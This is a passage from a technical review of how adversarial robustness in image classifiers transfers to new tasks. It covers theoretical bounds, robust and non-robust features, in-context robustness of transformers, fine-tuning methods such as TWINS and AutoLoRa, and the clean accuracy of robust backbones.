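Small head weights don't by themselves make a classifier more robust, though the theorem also seems to imply that they help. Halving every weight in a linear head halves both the gaps between scores and the lengths ‖W_y − W_j‖, so the criterion for a single image stays the same, and so does every decision. When the researchers penalised large weights, the longest weight vector in the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 backbone shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. They read this as a smaller loss of robustness,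 but it doesn't show that the classifier got more attacked images right.

Both theorems apply only to linear heads, because the length of a weight vector limits how much a linear layer can magnify a shift in the features. A head with hidden layers may magnify some shifts far more than others, and computing the corresponding limit is intractable for general neural networks. The theorems still hold if fine-tuning changes the backbone, but r changes too, so a score computed before fine-tuning no longer predicts the result.

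### A guarantee for other kinds of head

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, wanted to reduce the backbone's sensitivity directly during pretraining, without labels. Minimising the distance between features is a poor way to do this. A network can halve all its features, which halves r, but if the next layer doubles its weights to compensate, the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

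They avoid the problem by having the backbone output a probability distribution over features, p(z|x), in place of a single list of numbers. For each image it computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the head receives a random draw. The difference between the distributions for an image and its perturbed copy is measurable by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which rescaling the features does not change. Their theorem then bounds the loss under attack on any target task:

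$$L_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}+M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x+\delta)\big)\Big]}$$

In the proof, the head's loss always lies between 0 and M, so an attack that shifts probability from one set of features to another can raise the average loss by at most M times the probability shifted. Pinsker's inequality limits that probability to the square root of half the KL divergence. With M = 3 and an average divergence of 0.02, the loss can rise by at most 0.3. At a divergence of 2, the bound is uninformative because it allows a rise of M, and the loss can never exceed M.

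The head doesn't have to be linear for this argument to hold, but the loss must be capped. Nguyen and colleagues cap it by giving every class a probability of at least e^(−M). Because the probabilities must sum to 1, M must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 4.6 for 100 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The bound therefore gets looser as classes are added.

A more serious restriction is that every target task must have the same distribution of images as the source. The guarantee covers new labels for the same kind of image, but not a move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, and the experiments didn't test such a move. Nguyen and colleagues added the KL term to SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels, and trained heads on clean images from the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 42.56%, compared with 40.27% for RoCL, an earlier method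 that attacks SimCLR's training loss. The gain was similar on CIFAR-100, from 22.00% to 24.82%. These results were measured with PGD on a classifier that draws its features at random, and random classifiers can look more robust than they are.

Their paper also explains why pushing r towards zero would eventually do harm. Suppose two images from different classes are less than twice the attacker's perturbation budget apart. The attacker can then turn either one into the image halfway between them. Training that pulls each image's features towards those of its perturbed copies will pull both images' features towards those of this midpoint, and the head may no longer be able to separate them.

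### Robust and non-robust features

The bounds start from a backbone that is hard to disturb, without explaining what adversarial training changes to make it so. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

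$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, however fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs contain many non-robust features that predict the class but are invisible to people, and that adversarial examples work by reversing them. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such features because the attacker can use them to cause errors.

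To test this, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained classifier and, for each training image, picked another image at random. They altered the second image's pixels until the classifier's last-layer features for it matched those for the first, then gave it the first image's label. Anything left from the random starting image is unrelated to the label, so the new dataset should contain mainly the useful features that the robust classifier relied on. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training, without attacks. It had good accuracy on the original test images and considerable accuracy under attack.

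A new network trained on a dataset built with an ordinary classifier also had good clean accuracy, but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, which makes it unlikely that the images just encoded the old network's weights.

The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong: a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". But a network trained only on these relabelled images did well on the original, correctly labelled test images.

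On this account, an adversarially trained backbone protects a new task because it has few fragile features. A head trained on clean images will use any feature that helps, but most of the available ones are hard to disturb. This would also explain why the protection is only partial, since whether a feature is robust depends on the labels as well as on the backbone. Suppose an attack can shift a feature by 0.5 on any image. If the feature's average agreement with the labels is 0.9 on the source task, 0.4 remains under attack and the feature counts as robust. If its average agreement is only 0.3 on the target task, the attack lowers it to −0.2. A head trained on clean images will still use that feature, and an attacker can reverse it.

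Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features, so a network trained on those examples learns nothing that works on ordinary images.

### Does the robustness lie in the features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. So they used the 2019 procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes). They trained networks on these datasets in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then added a linear head to each network and divided the resulting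 accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original images.

Training with labels on the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet gave 0.645 of normal accuracy, while contrastive learning gave 0.074 and noise removal gave 0.141. On the robust version, the three methods gave 0.880, 0.775 and 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one learning method than to real information about the images.

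That may go too far, because the non-robust images were made by matching the features of a network trained with labels, which would discard any fragile patterns that only the other methods use. The experiment therefore shows that the non-robust features from supervised training are of little use to the other methods, but not whether each method has useful non-robust features of its own. The result for robust features doesn't have this problem. Those features also came from a network trained with labels, yet they helped all the other methods, which is encouraging for transfer.

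Li and colleagues' second finding fits the 2019 account less well. The networks they trained without labels on the robust images were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, and even the one trained with labels had only limited robustness under the L∞ norm. So a dataset restricted to robust features is not enough to produce a robust network. This doesn't contradict the frozen-backbone results, because those come from reusing the adversarially trained network itself, while Li and colleagues trained new networks on images derived from one. A new network can learn to respond to the same shapes and colours and still react strongly to tiny changes in them. The low sensitivity seems to be a property of the adversarially trained backbone, which is consistent with the linear bound.

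### A proof that adversarial pretraining can be enough

None of this proves that adversarial training on some tasks will produce a model that is robust on others, but Kumano proves it for one idealised family of tasks. In each task, one class of points forms a Gaussian cloud around a mean μ, the other class is its mirror image, and both are turned by a random rotation that differs between tasks. A transformer with fixed weights has to infer the rotation from N clean, labelled examples in its prompt. The prompt also contains one unlabelled query, which the attacker may move by a limited L2 distance.

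The standard of comparison is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve even if it knew the rotation. For these clouds the best classifier is linear. If the variation in different directions is uncorrelated, it gives direction i the weight

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where μ_i is the mean in that direction, λ_i is the variance, and τ is a number that is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Suppose the first direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker the weights are 1 and 10. The second direction, where the signal is weak but very steady, then adds as much to the average score as the first (10 × 0.1 and 1 × 1). With an L2 budget of 0.51, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The second direction now adds only about 0.01 to the average score and the first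 adds 0.5. The classifier has almost stopped using the second direction, because the attacker can easily overwhelm a mean of 0.1.

Kumano's error formula gives the first classifier an error rate of about 8% on clean points and 99% on attacked ones. For the second, the rates are about 15% and 31%. The steady, weak direction behaves like a non-robust feature, and giving it up lowers clean accuracy.

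Kumano's main theorem covers transformers with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step. Suppose such a transformer has enough layers and its training finds the weights with the lowest adversarial loss over T pretraining tasks. Given N examples in the prompt, its error on any new task in the family then exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most order 1/√T + 1/N. This bound approaches zero only if both T and N grow, because more pretraining tasks improve the general rule for weighting directions, while more examples in the prompt improve the estimate of the rotation.

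A transformer with standard pretraining learns the weights for τ = 0 instead. Its excess error under attack converges to a positive value however much data it gets, unless the variance is the same in every direction that carries signal. In that case, the standard and robust weights point the same way, so standard pretraining is good enough.

"Enough layers" means at least as many as there are different variances among the directions that carry signal. One layer can weight the directions only in proportion to their means. Each further layer lets the transformer multiply by the variances once more, and the optimal weighting may need as many layers as there are different variances. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and ten different variances, ten layers essentially reached the robust Bayes error, and two layers came close. This matters in practice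 because a dataset with 3,072 pixel values could have thousands of different variances, and transformers have far fewer layers than that.

### What the robust transformer gives up

Kumano proves that the loss of clean accuracy in the worked example occurs generally, even with unlimited tasks and examples, again except when the relevant variances are all equal. In simulations with 1,000 pretraining tasks and 1,000 examples per prompt, the adversarially trained transformer had 94.0% accuracy on clean inputs and 77.6% under attack. The standard transformer had 98.4% on clean inputs and 45.1% under attack.

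Robust prediction can also take more examples than standard prediction. Kumano considers a case in which the attacker can cancel almost all of the distance between a class mean and the boundary. Standard prediction then needs one example to get within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, although the theorem does not specify the constant multiplier. In the simulations, robust accuracy rose from 67.8% with ten examples to 75.5% with 50 and 77.5% with 500.

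### How close is this to real systems?

These theorems cover a much simpler setting than an image backbone with a new head. The transformer's output is linear in the query, so the worst attack can be calculated exactly without PGD, whereas real image classifiers are highly nonlinear. The attacker doesn't change the examples in the prompt. Most importantly, all tasks share the same means and variances and differ only by a rotation, so the rule for which directions to trust remains correct on every new task. That isn't guaranteed for real target tasks. Kumano also assumes that training finds the best weights, and proves this for gradual optimisation only in the case of a two-layer model with at most two different variances and one trainable matrix.

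Even so, the result is much stronger than its predecessor. Kumano describes an earlier 2026 paper, written with Hiroshi Kera and Toshihiko Yamasaki, as showing that a single-layer linear transformer could adapt robustly to new tasks, but only for data whose features came in two sizes. That paper also bounded only the average margin under attack, which doesn't determine accuracy. If one image has a margin of +10 and nine have a margin of −1, the average is positive but nine of the ten are misclassified.

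Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on real images. Each task was to distinguish two classes absent from pretraining, given 50 clean examples of each. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

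The attacker directly changed the few hundred summary numbers that the transformers received for each image, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on pixels. Because the two classes were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack. The robust transformer beat that baseline on Caltech-256, but only by very little on Tiny-ImageNet.

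## What happens to robustness when the whole backbone is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning every layer of a robust backbone on clean images can destroy nearly all the robustness that the backbone passes on when frozen. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with almost no constraint on how much its features could change. Clean accuracy reached 89.07%, but robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 0.61%, compared with 17.70% for the frozen backbone.

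Penalising changes to the backbone's features during fine-tuning prevents much of this loss, keeping about as much robustness as freezing the backbone does. Fine-tuning on adversarially perturbed target images takes far more compute but usually produces a much more robust classifier.

### Why clean fine-tuning erases robustness

The clean loss depends only on the network's output for unperturbed training images, so an update can make the backbone more sensitive to perturbations without increasing the loss. Many such updates also reduce the loss, because features that are easy to perturb help to predict the labels.

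In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) analyse how fine-tuning affects robustness using a simple model from earlier work, in which one feature is strongly related to the label and many others are weakly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.0233 for one class and −0.0233 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature predicts the class correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.0466 towards the other class, the sign of the average is wrong 99% of the time.

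If the strong feature alone is correct 90% of the time, using the weak features cuts the clean error from 10% to 1%. Adversarial training makes a backbone ignore the weak features, but fine-tuning on clean data favors using them again.

### Penalising changes to the features

To limit this forgetting, Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called Learning without Forgetting, designed to stop networks losing old skills as they learn new ones. They added a penalty to the clean loss:

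$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(h_w(z(x,\theta)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z(x,\theta^{*})\big\|_2\Big]$$

θ* stands for the original robust weights and θ for the weights during fine-tuning. The second term is the distance between an image's new features and its original ones, and λ sets how much that distance counts. They trained only the head for the first 10,000 steps, then updated the backbone as well for another 10,000, except for the parameters of its normalization layers.

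The table shows their results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | Share surviving attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 | 5.5 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 | 18.8 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 | 22.2 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 | 22.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 | 25.4 |
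| Frozen backbone | 72.05 | 17.70 | 24.6 |

At λ = 0.005, the fine-tuned network was as robust as the frozen one and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. A frozen standard backbone still had higher clean accuracy, at 83.05%. Lowering λ below 0.005 raised clean accuracy by up to another ten points but removed nearly all the robustness.

The researchers used data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image) when they trained the head on the frozen backbone, but not when they fine-tuned. To save time when fine-tuning, they computed the original features once and stored them, so they couldn't alter the images during training. Augmentation usually improves clean accuracy, so the benefit of fine-tuning may be larger than the table shows.

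They could not reuse the stored features for altered copies, because a copy's features were on average about 5.5 away from those of the original image. This distance also helps to interpret λ, since a shift of 5.5 adds about 0.03 to the loss at λ = 0.005 and 0.55 at λ = 0.1. For comparison, random guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

The best λ depends on the task. In the experiment that split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, the frozen backbone had 58.48% clean accuracy and 15.86% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning with λ = 0.005 gave 66.96% clean accuracy but 10.52% robust accuracy, while λ = 0.01 gave 63.32% and 15.68%. An engineer therefore has to attack networks trained with different values of λ to choose one, even though the training itself needs no attacks.

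How much robustness a network loses in fine-tuning also seems to depend on how much it still has to learn. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on the clean CIFAR-10 images. Even with λ at 0.00001, robust accuracy barely changed, from 45.84% to 45.31%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.25% to 88.16%. This is probably because the network already classified its training images correctly, so using fragile features could reduce the clean loss only slightly. On a new task, using them could reduce the loss much more.

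Like the clean loss, the penalty uses only unperturbed images, so a network could match all the original features on those images and still respond differently to attacked ones. In these experiments that mostly didn't happen, perhaps because fine-tuning started from the robust weights and the penalty created little pressure to change them. But robustness on the new tasks was measured only with PGD-20, which may overstate it.

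### Adversarial fine-tuning on the target task

Adversarial fine-tuning addresses the cause by computing the loss on attacked images from the new task, so relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, showed that adversarial training on the new task works much better when it starts from a robust backbone than from scratch.

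"Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty" (Hendrycks et al., 2019) adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned the whole network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning took five epochs, compared with 100 for adversarial training from scratch. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 57.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% from scratch, and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.3%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same with either method on both datasets.

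The gain depended little on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data and repeated the test with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. The type of attack used in pretraining mattered more. Neither pretraining with targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen wrong class, nor pretraining without attacks provided substantial robustness.

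Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, ran the strongest test, a 100-step attack with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The fine-tuned network's robust accuracy fell to 52.9%. This is still 7.1 points above the network trained from scratch, which was tested only against the weaker attack, so the true gap may be wider. With only 1,000 images, the 52.9% figure could be off by about three points either way.

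### TWINS: keeping the pretraining statistics

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked whether adversarial fine-tuning makes full use of a robust backbone. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned all its weights with PGD-10 at 8/255.

Liu and colleagues first tried adding the feature-distance penalty. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Training on selected pretraining images alongside the target images didn't help either. They suggest that both methods constrain the network too strongly. This is compatible with the penalty's earlier success in clean fine-tuning, where nothing else preserved robustness. In adversarial fine-tuning the loss already preserves it, and the penalty mainly limits what the network can learn about the new task.

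TWINS instead preserves something much smaller from pretraining, the statistics used by a ResNet's batch normalization layers. These layers subtract the mean from each internal signal and divide by its standard deviation. During ordinary training, they calculate both statistics from the current batch of images. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share all their other weights. One normalizes with the statistics from adversarial pretraining, and the other with those of the current batch. Each copy receives half the attacked images, and the sum of their losses determines the update. Only the second copy is kept after training, so TWINS adds almost no computation.

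The pretraining statistics seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, clean and robust accuracy both fell. But this version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets, which suggests that the method has a second benefit that doesn't depend on those statistics.

Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of TWINS to its gradients. In a layer with ordinary batch normalization, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Training also steadily shrinks the weights to prevent overfitting, which makes the gradients larger and noisier without leading to a better solution. Fixed statistics remove this dependence of gradient size on weight size. TWINS had larger gradients that were no noisier relative to their size, and its weights moved away from the pretrained ones faster. So staying close to the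 pretrained weights does not explain how robustness is preserved when the target images are attacked.

On five datasets, TWINS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.21 points over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 0.69 points over TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images. However, accuracy was slightly lower with TWINS on Caltech-256 and the bird dataset CUB-200 in the first comparison, and 1.62 points lower on Caltech-256 in the second.

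The largest gain in the first comparison, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, is probably due in part to an unusually poor baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 23.47% from the backbone pretrained at 4/255, compared with 24.76% from the one pretrained at 1/255. With backbones pretrained at 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, TWINS gained only 0.8 to 1.2 points.

### AutoLoRa: separating the clean and adversarial losses

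Many fine-tuning methods, including TRADES, combine a clean loss with an adversarial one. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) measured the direction in which each loss pushed the backbone's weights. The two directions were often nearly unrelated and sometimes opposed. They argue that this conflict makes training unstable and reduces robustness.

Their solution sends clean images through a temporary side branch. The branch adds a correction BA to the backbone's weights, where B and A are thin matrices with fewer than 5% as many parameters as the backbone. The loss for a clean image x and its attacked copy x̃ is

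$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde x),\,f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, f is the whole classifier, and the bar over θ means the term containing it does not update the backbone. The clean loss therefore trains the branch, and only the attacked images train the backbone directly. The KL term pulls the backbone's predictions for attacked images towards the branch's predictions for clean ones, so the backbone learns from clean images indirectly. After training, the engineer discards the branch.

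The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically during training. λ₁ is the branch's error rate on clean training images, and λ₂ is six times its accuracy. When the branch is right half the time, the weights are 0.5 and 3, and when it is right 90% of the time, they are 0.1 and 5.4. So training concentrates on clean images first and relies more on the branch's predictions as they improve.

Xu and colleagues used adversarially trained ImageNet backbones to compare AutoLoRa with TWINS and with plain fine-tuning on both losses. The table gives their ResNet-50 results as percentages, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 second.

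| Target task | Plain adversarial fine-tuning | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| Textures | 52.99 / 23.35 | 54.22 / 23.88 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 62.68 / 12.73 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
| CUB-200 | 57.27 / 23.09 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

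AutoLoRa had the highest robust accuracy on every dataset, averaging 1.7 points above plain fine-tuning and 1.2 above TWINS. The gains with a smaller ResNet-18 were similar. TWINS beat plain fine-tuning by only about half a point, slightly less than the gain over TRADES reported in the TWINS paper. On Stanford Dogs, AutoLoRa's advantage over plain fine-tuning was 4.71 points under AutoAttack but 0.45 under PGD-10, so testing with only PGD-10, the weaker attack, would have missed most of the advantage.

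Separating the two losses may not have caused the improvement, because AutoLoRa also trains the backbone to give attacked images their correct labels, whereas the adversarial part of the plain method only matches predictions for clean and attacked images. AutoLoRa's automatic learning rate probably doesn't explain the improvement, since adding it to TWINS did not improve robust accuracy. All the accuracies may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the version of each network with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images.

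The choice of starting backbone makes a much larger difference than any of these refinements. With ordinary adversarial training on CUB-200, Liu and colleagues measured 3.7% robust accuracy against PGD-10 when starting from random weights and 26.6% when starting from the robust backbone, with a standard backbone in between. On Caltech-256, the robust backbone raised robust accuracy against the same attack from 31.8% to 48.4%.

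A backbone pretrained with a small perturbation budget can still be useful when the whole network is fine-tuned. On the texture dataset, a ResNet-18 pretrained at 1/255 and fine-tuned with AutoLoRa reached 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, compared with 27.63% for one pretrained at 8/255. Robustness depends much more on the pretraining budget when the backbone is frozen.

### Which weights should be updated?

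Adversarial fine-tuning can update the whole backbone, part of it, or only the head. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained only the last layer on adversarial examples, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. Updating the whole network raised it by 10.8 and 7.4 points, respectively.

Whether full fine-tuning gives more robustness than freezing the backbone seems to depend on the attack budget and the target dataset. On Stanford Dogs, the frozen Swin-B tested by Hua and colleagues lost its lead when the attack exceeded the pretraining budget, but its 30.9% accuracy under AutoAttack was still far above the 17.44% of the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 in the AutoLoRa experiments. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 did better, with 52.00% against 26.6% for the frozen Swin-B. This comparison is loose because the two networks have different architectures, but it fits the earlier evidence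 that freezing works best when the target images are few and resemble ImageNet's.

Methods that train only a small number of weights are popular because they save memory. LoRA adds low-rank corrections to existing weight matrices, adapters add small new layers, and BitFit changes only the bias terms, the constants added inside each layer. Despite its name, AutoLoRa updates the whole backbone and discards the low-rank part, so it is not one of these methods.

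The 2025 study by Li and colleagues is this report's widest comparison of fine-tuning methods, with 231 fine-tuned models, but it started from a vision transformer with standard rather than adversarial pretraining. They fine-tuned it on clean images and attacked it with PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after about 400 steps, then fell to about 10% as training continued. They scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, Compacter, a compressed adapter, scored 0.34 and BitFit 0.33, while full fine-tuning scored 0.26 and training only the head 0.24.

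That ranking probably doesn't hold for robust backbones. Training only the head did poorly because the frozen transformer had little robustness to preserve. When the backbone is robust, training only the head is the safest choice for clean fine-tuning. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models to future work.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes using gradients of the adversarial loss to identify the weights most relevant to robustness. The method updates those weights on attacked images and freezes the rest. It adds no layers and can start from any pretrained model, robust or not.

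### The risk from a public backbone

A public backbone can help an attacker who has never seen the model fine-tuned from it. The attacker can search for a perturbation that moves an image's features as far as possible in the public backbone, without needing the new head or the target labels. If fine-tuning changed the backbone only slightly, the same perturbation is likely to move the private model's features too. Arakelyan (2024) studies this risk in a chapter of *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, building substitute models from different combinations of facts about a target model and testing whether attacks on them transfer.

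Freezing the backbone, or penalising changes to its features, keeps the private model close to the public one, so attacks built on the public backbone transfer more easily. If the backbone is robust, however, perturbations within the budget move its features less, which leaves the attacker less to exploit. A reliable white-box result also covers an attacker who knows only the backbone, so the owner of a model built on public weights should rely on that result rather than on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret.

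## Do robust backbones give better or worse ordinary accuracy on new tasks?

Convolutional backbones adversarially trained on ImageNet often give higher clean accuracy on a new task than standard ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. The gain is largest when the backbone stays frozen and the target images are small ones enlarged to ImageNet size, or when there are few target images to train on. With full fine-tuning and plenty of images, the gain is usually about one percentage point or less. Some experiments with frozen backbones and recent studies of CLIP found a loss in clean accuracy instead.

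### Twelve target datasets

Salman and colleagues took four ResNets of different sizes and trained each on ImageNet, once with standard training and once with adversarial training at each of nine L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.80% with standard training to 62.83% at a budget of 3. They then reused the networks on 12 other datasets, training only on clean images, and compared the best standard network with the best robust one for each dataset. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the standard network first.

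| Target dataset | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 / 95.50 | 97.72 / 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 / 81.16 | 86.20 / 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 / 92.54 | 94.85 / 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 / 85.16 | 86.54 / 87.92 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 / 44.24 | 86.19 / 86.26 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 / 50.75 | 75.90 / 76.41 |
| Stanford Cars | 44.54 / 51.35 | 91.37 / 91.37 |
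| Textures | 70.32 / 70.38 | 76.11 / 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 / 92.05 | 97.13 / 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 / 69.32 | 88.61 / 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 / 92.08 | 94.43 / 94.36 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 / 58.80 | 63.90 / 64.97 |

The robust networks' average advantage is 5.2 points with frozen backbones and less than 0.8 points after full fine-tuning. More than half of the total gain with frozen backbones comes from the two CIFAR datasets.

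There were also nine times as many robust candidates as standard ones. Salman and colleagues chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, which removes the effect of luck in training the head. But luck in the ImageNet training seems to remain, since they appear to have trained only one network for each architecture and budget.

The results for their widest network, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, raise a bigger doubt. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.01 can hardly make a network robust, because that budget, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input, changes each value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Compared with standard training, it moved ImageNet accuracy only from 77.91% to 78.02%. Yet with the backbone frozen, accuracy rose from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.68% to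 72.88% on CIFAR-100. The three smaller architectures showed no comparable gain, so some other difference between the wide standard network and its robust versions seems a more likely cause than robustness.

Without the widest network, the results still show gains of about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100 with frozen backbones, but the average gain on the other ten datasets falls from about 2.6 points to 0.8. The paper's finding that robust networks keep improving with width while standard ones level off also depends partly on this network.

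### How a less accurate source can transfer better

Kornblith, Shlens and Le found in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Salman and colleagues suggest that this still holds among equally robust networks, and that robustness separately affects transfer.

To test this, they trained six more architectures at an L2 budget of 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The robust networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12% and closely predicted their CIFAR-10 accuracy (R² = 0.97, compared with 0.79 for standard versions of the same architectures). The robust DenseNet-161 was 11 points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet but more accurate on CIFAR-10 (98.67% against 97.84%). However, on Pets and Caltech-256, all six robust networks were less accurate than their standard versions, so a budget of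 3 helps only on some targets.

ImageNet accuracy measures how well a network separates ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. Some of the fragile patterns that help with this may be missing from another dataset or unrelated to its labels. A backbone that ignores them loses accuracy on ImageNet but may lose little on the new task. Salman and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that it is much easier to approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features than from a standard network's. This suggests that robust features retain more of an image's visible content, but they consider it an open question why robust backbones transfer better.

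### Why the best budget differs between datasets

The best L2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but it was usually about a tenth as large for the other datasets. With a frozen ResNet-50, for example, accuracy on Birdsnap was 48.35% after standard training, 49.19% at a budget of 0.1 and 37.10% at a budget of 3.

Salman and colleagues think the difference depends on how much fine detail a task requires. Two bird species may differ only in small markings, while a frog and a truck differ in almost everything. Suppose two classes differ in a single pixel, 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Adversarial training at a budget of 3 teaches a backbone to ignore changes of that size, so a new head may be unable to tell the classes apart. A standard backbone might still detect the difference.

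They tested this by shrinking all the target images to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again. With the frozen ResNet-50, Birdsnap accuracy was then 13.85% for the standard backbone and 22.98% for the robust backbone trained at a budget of 3. On Caltech-101, the same robust backbone went from slightly behind the standard one on the original images (87.43% against 88.95%) to far ahead (78.86% against 56.55%). The labels hadn't changed, so the best budget must depend partly on image resolution.

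This fits their explanation, but a simpler one is also possible. Small pictures are blurry when enlarged, and a standard backbone trained on sharp photographs may rely on fine detail that these pictures lack. The robust backbone would then do better because it relies less on such detail, and other ways of reducing that reliance should help too.

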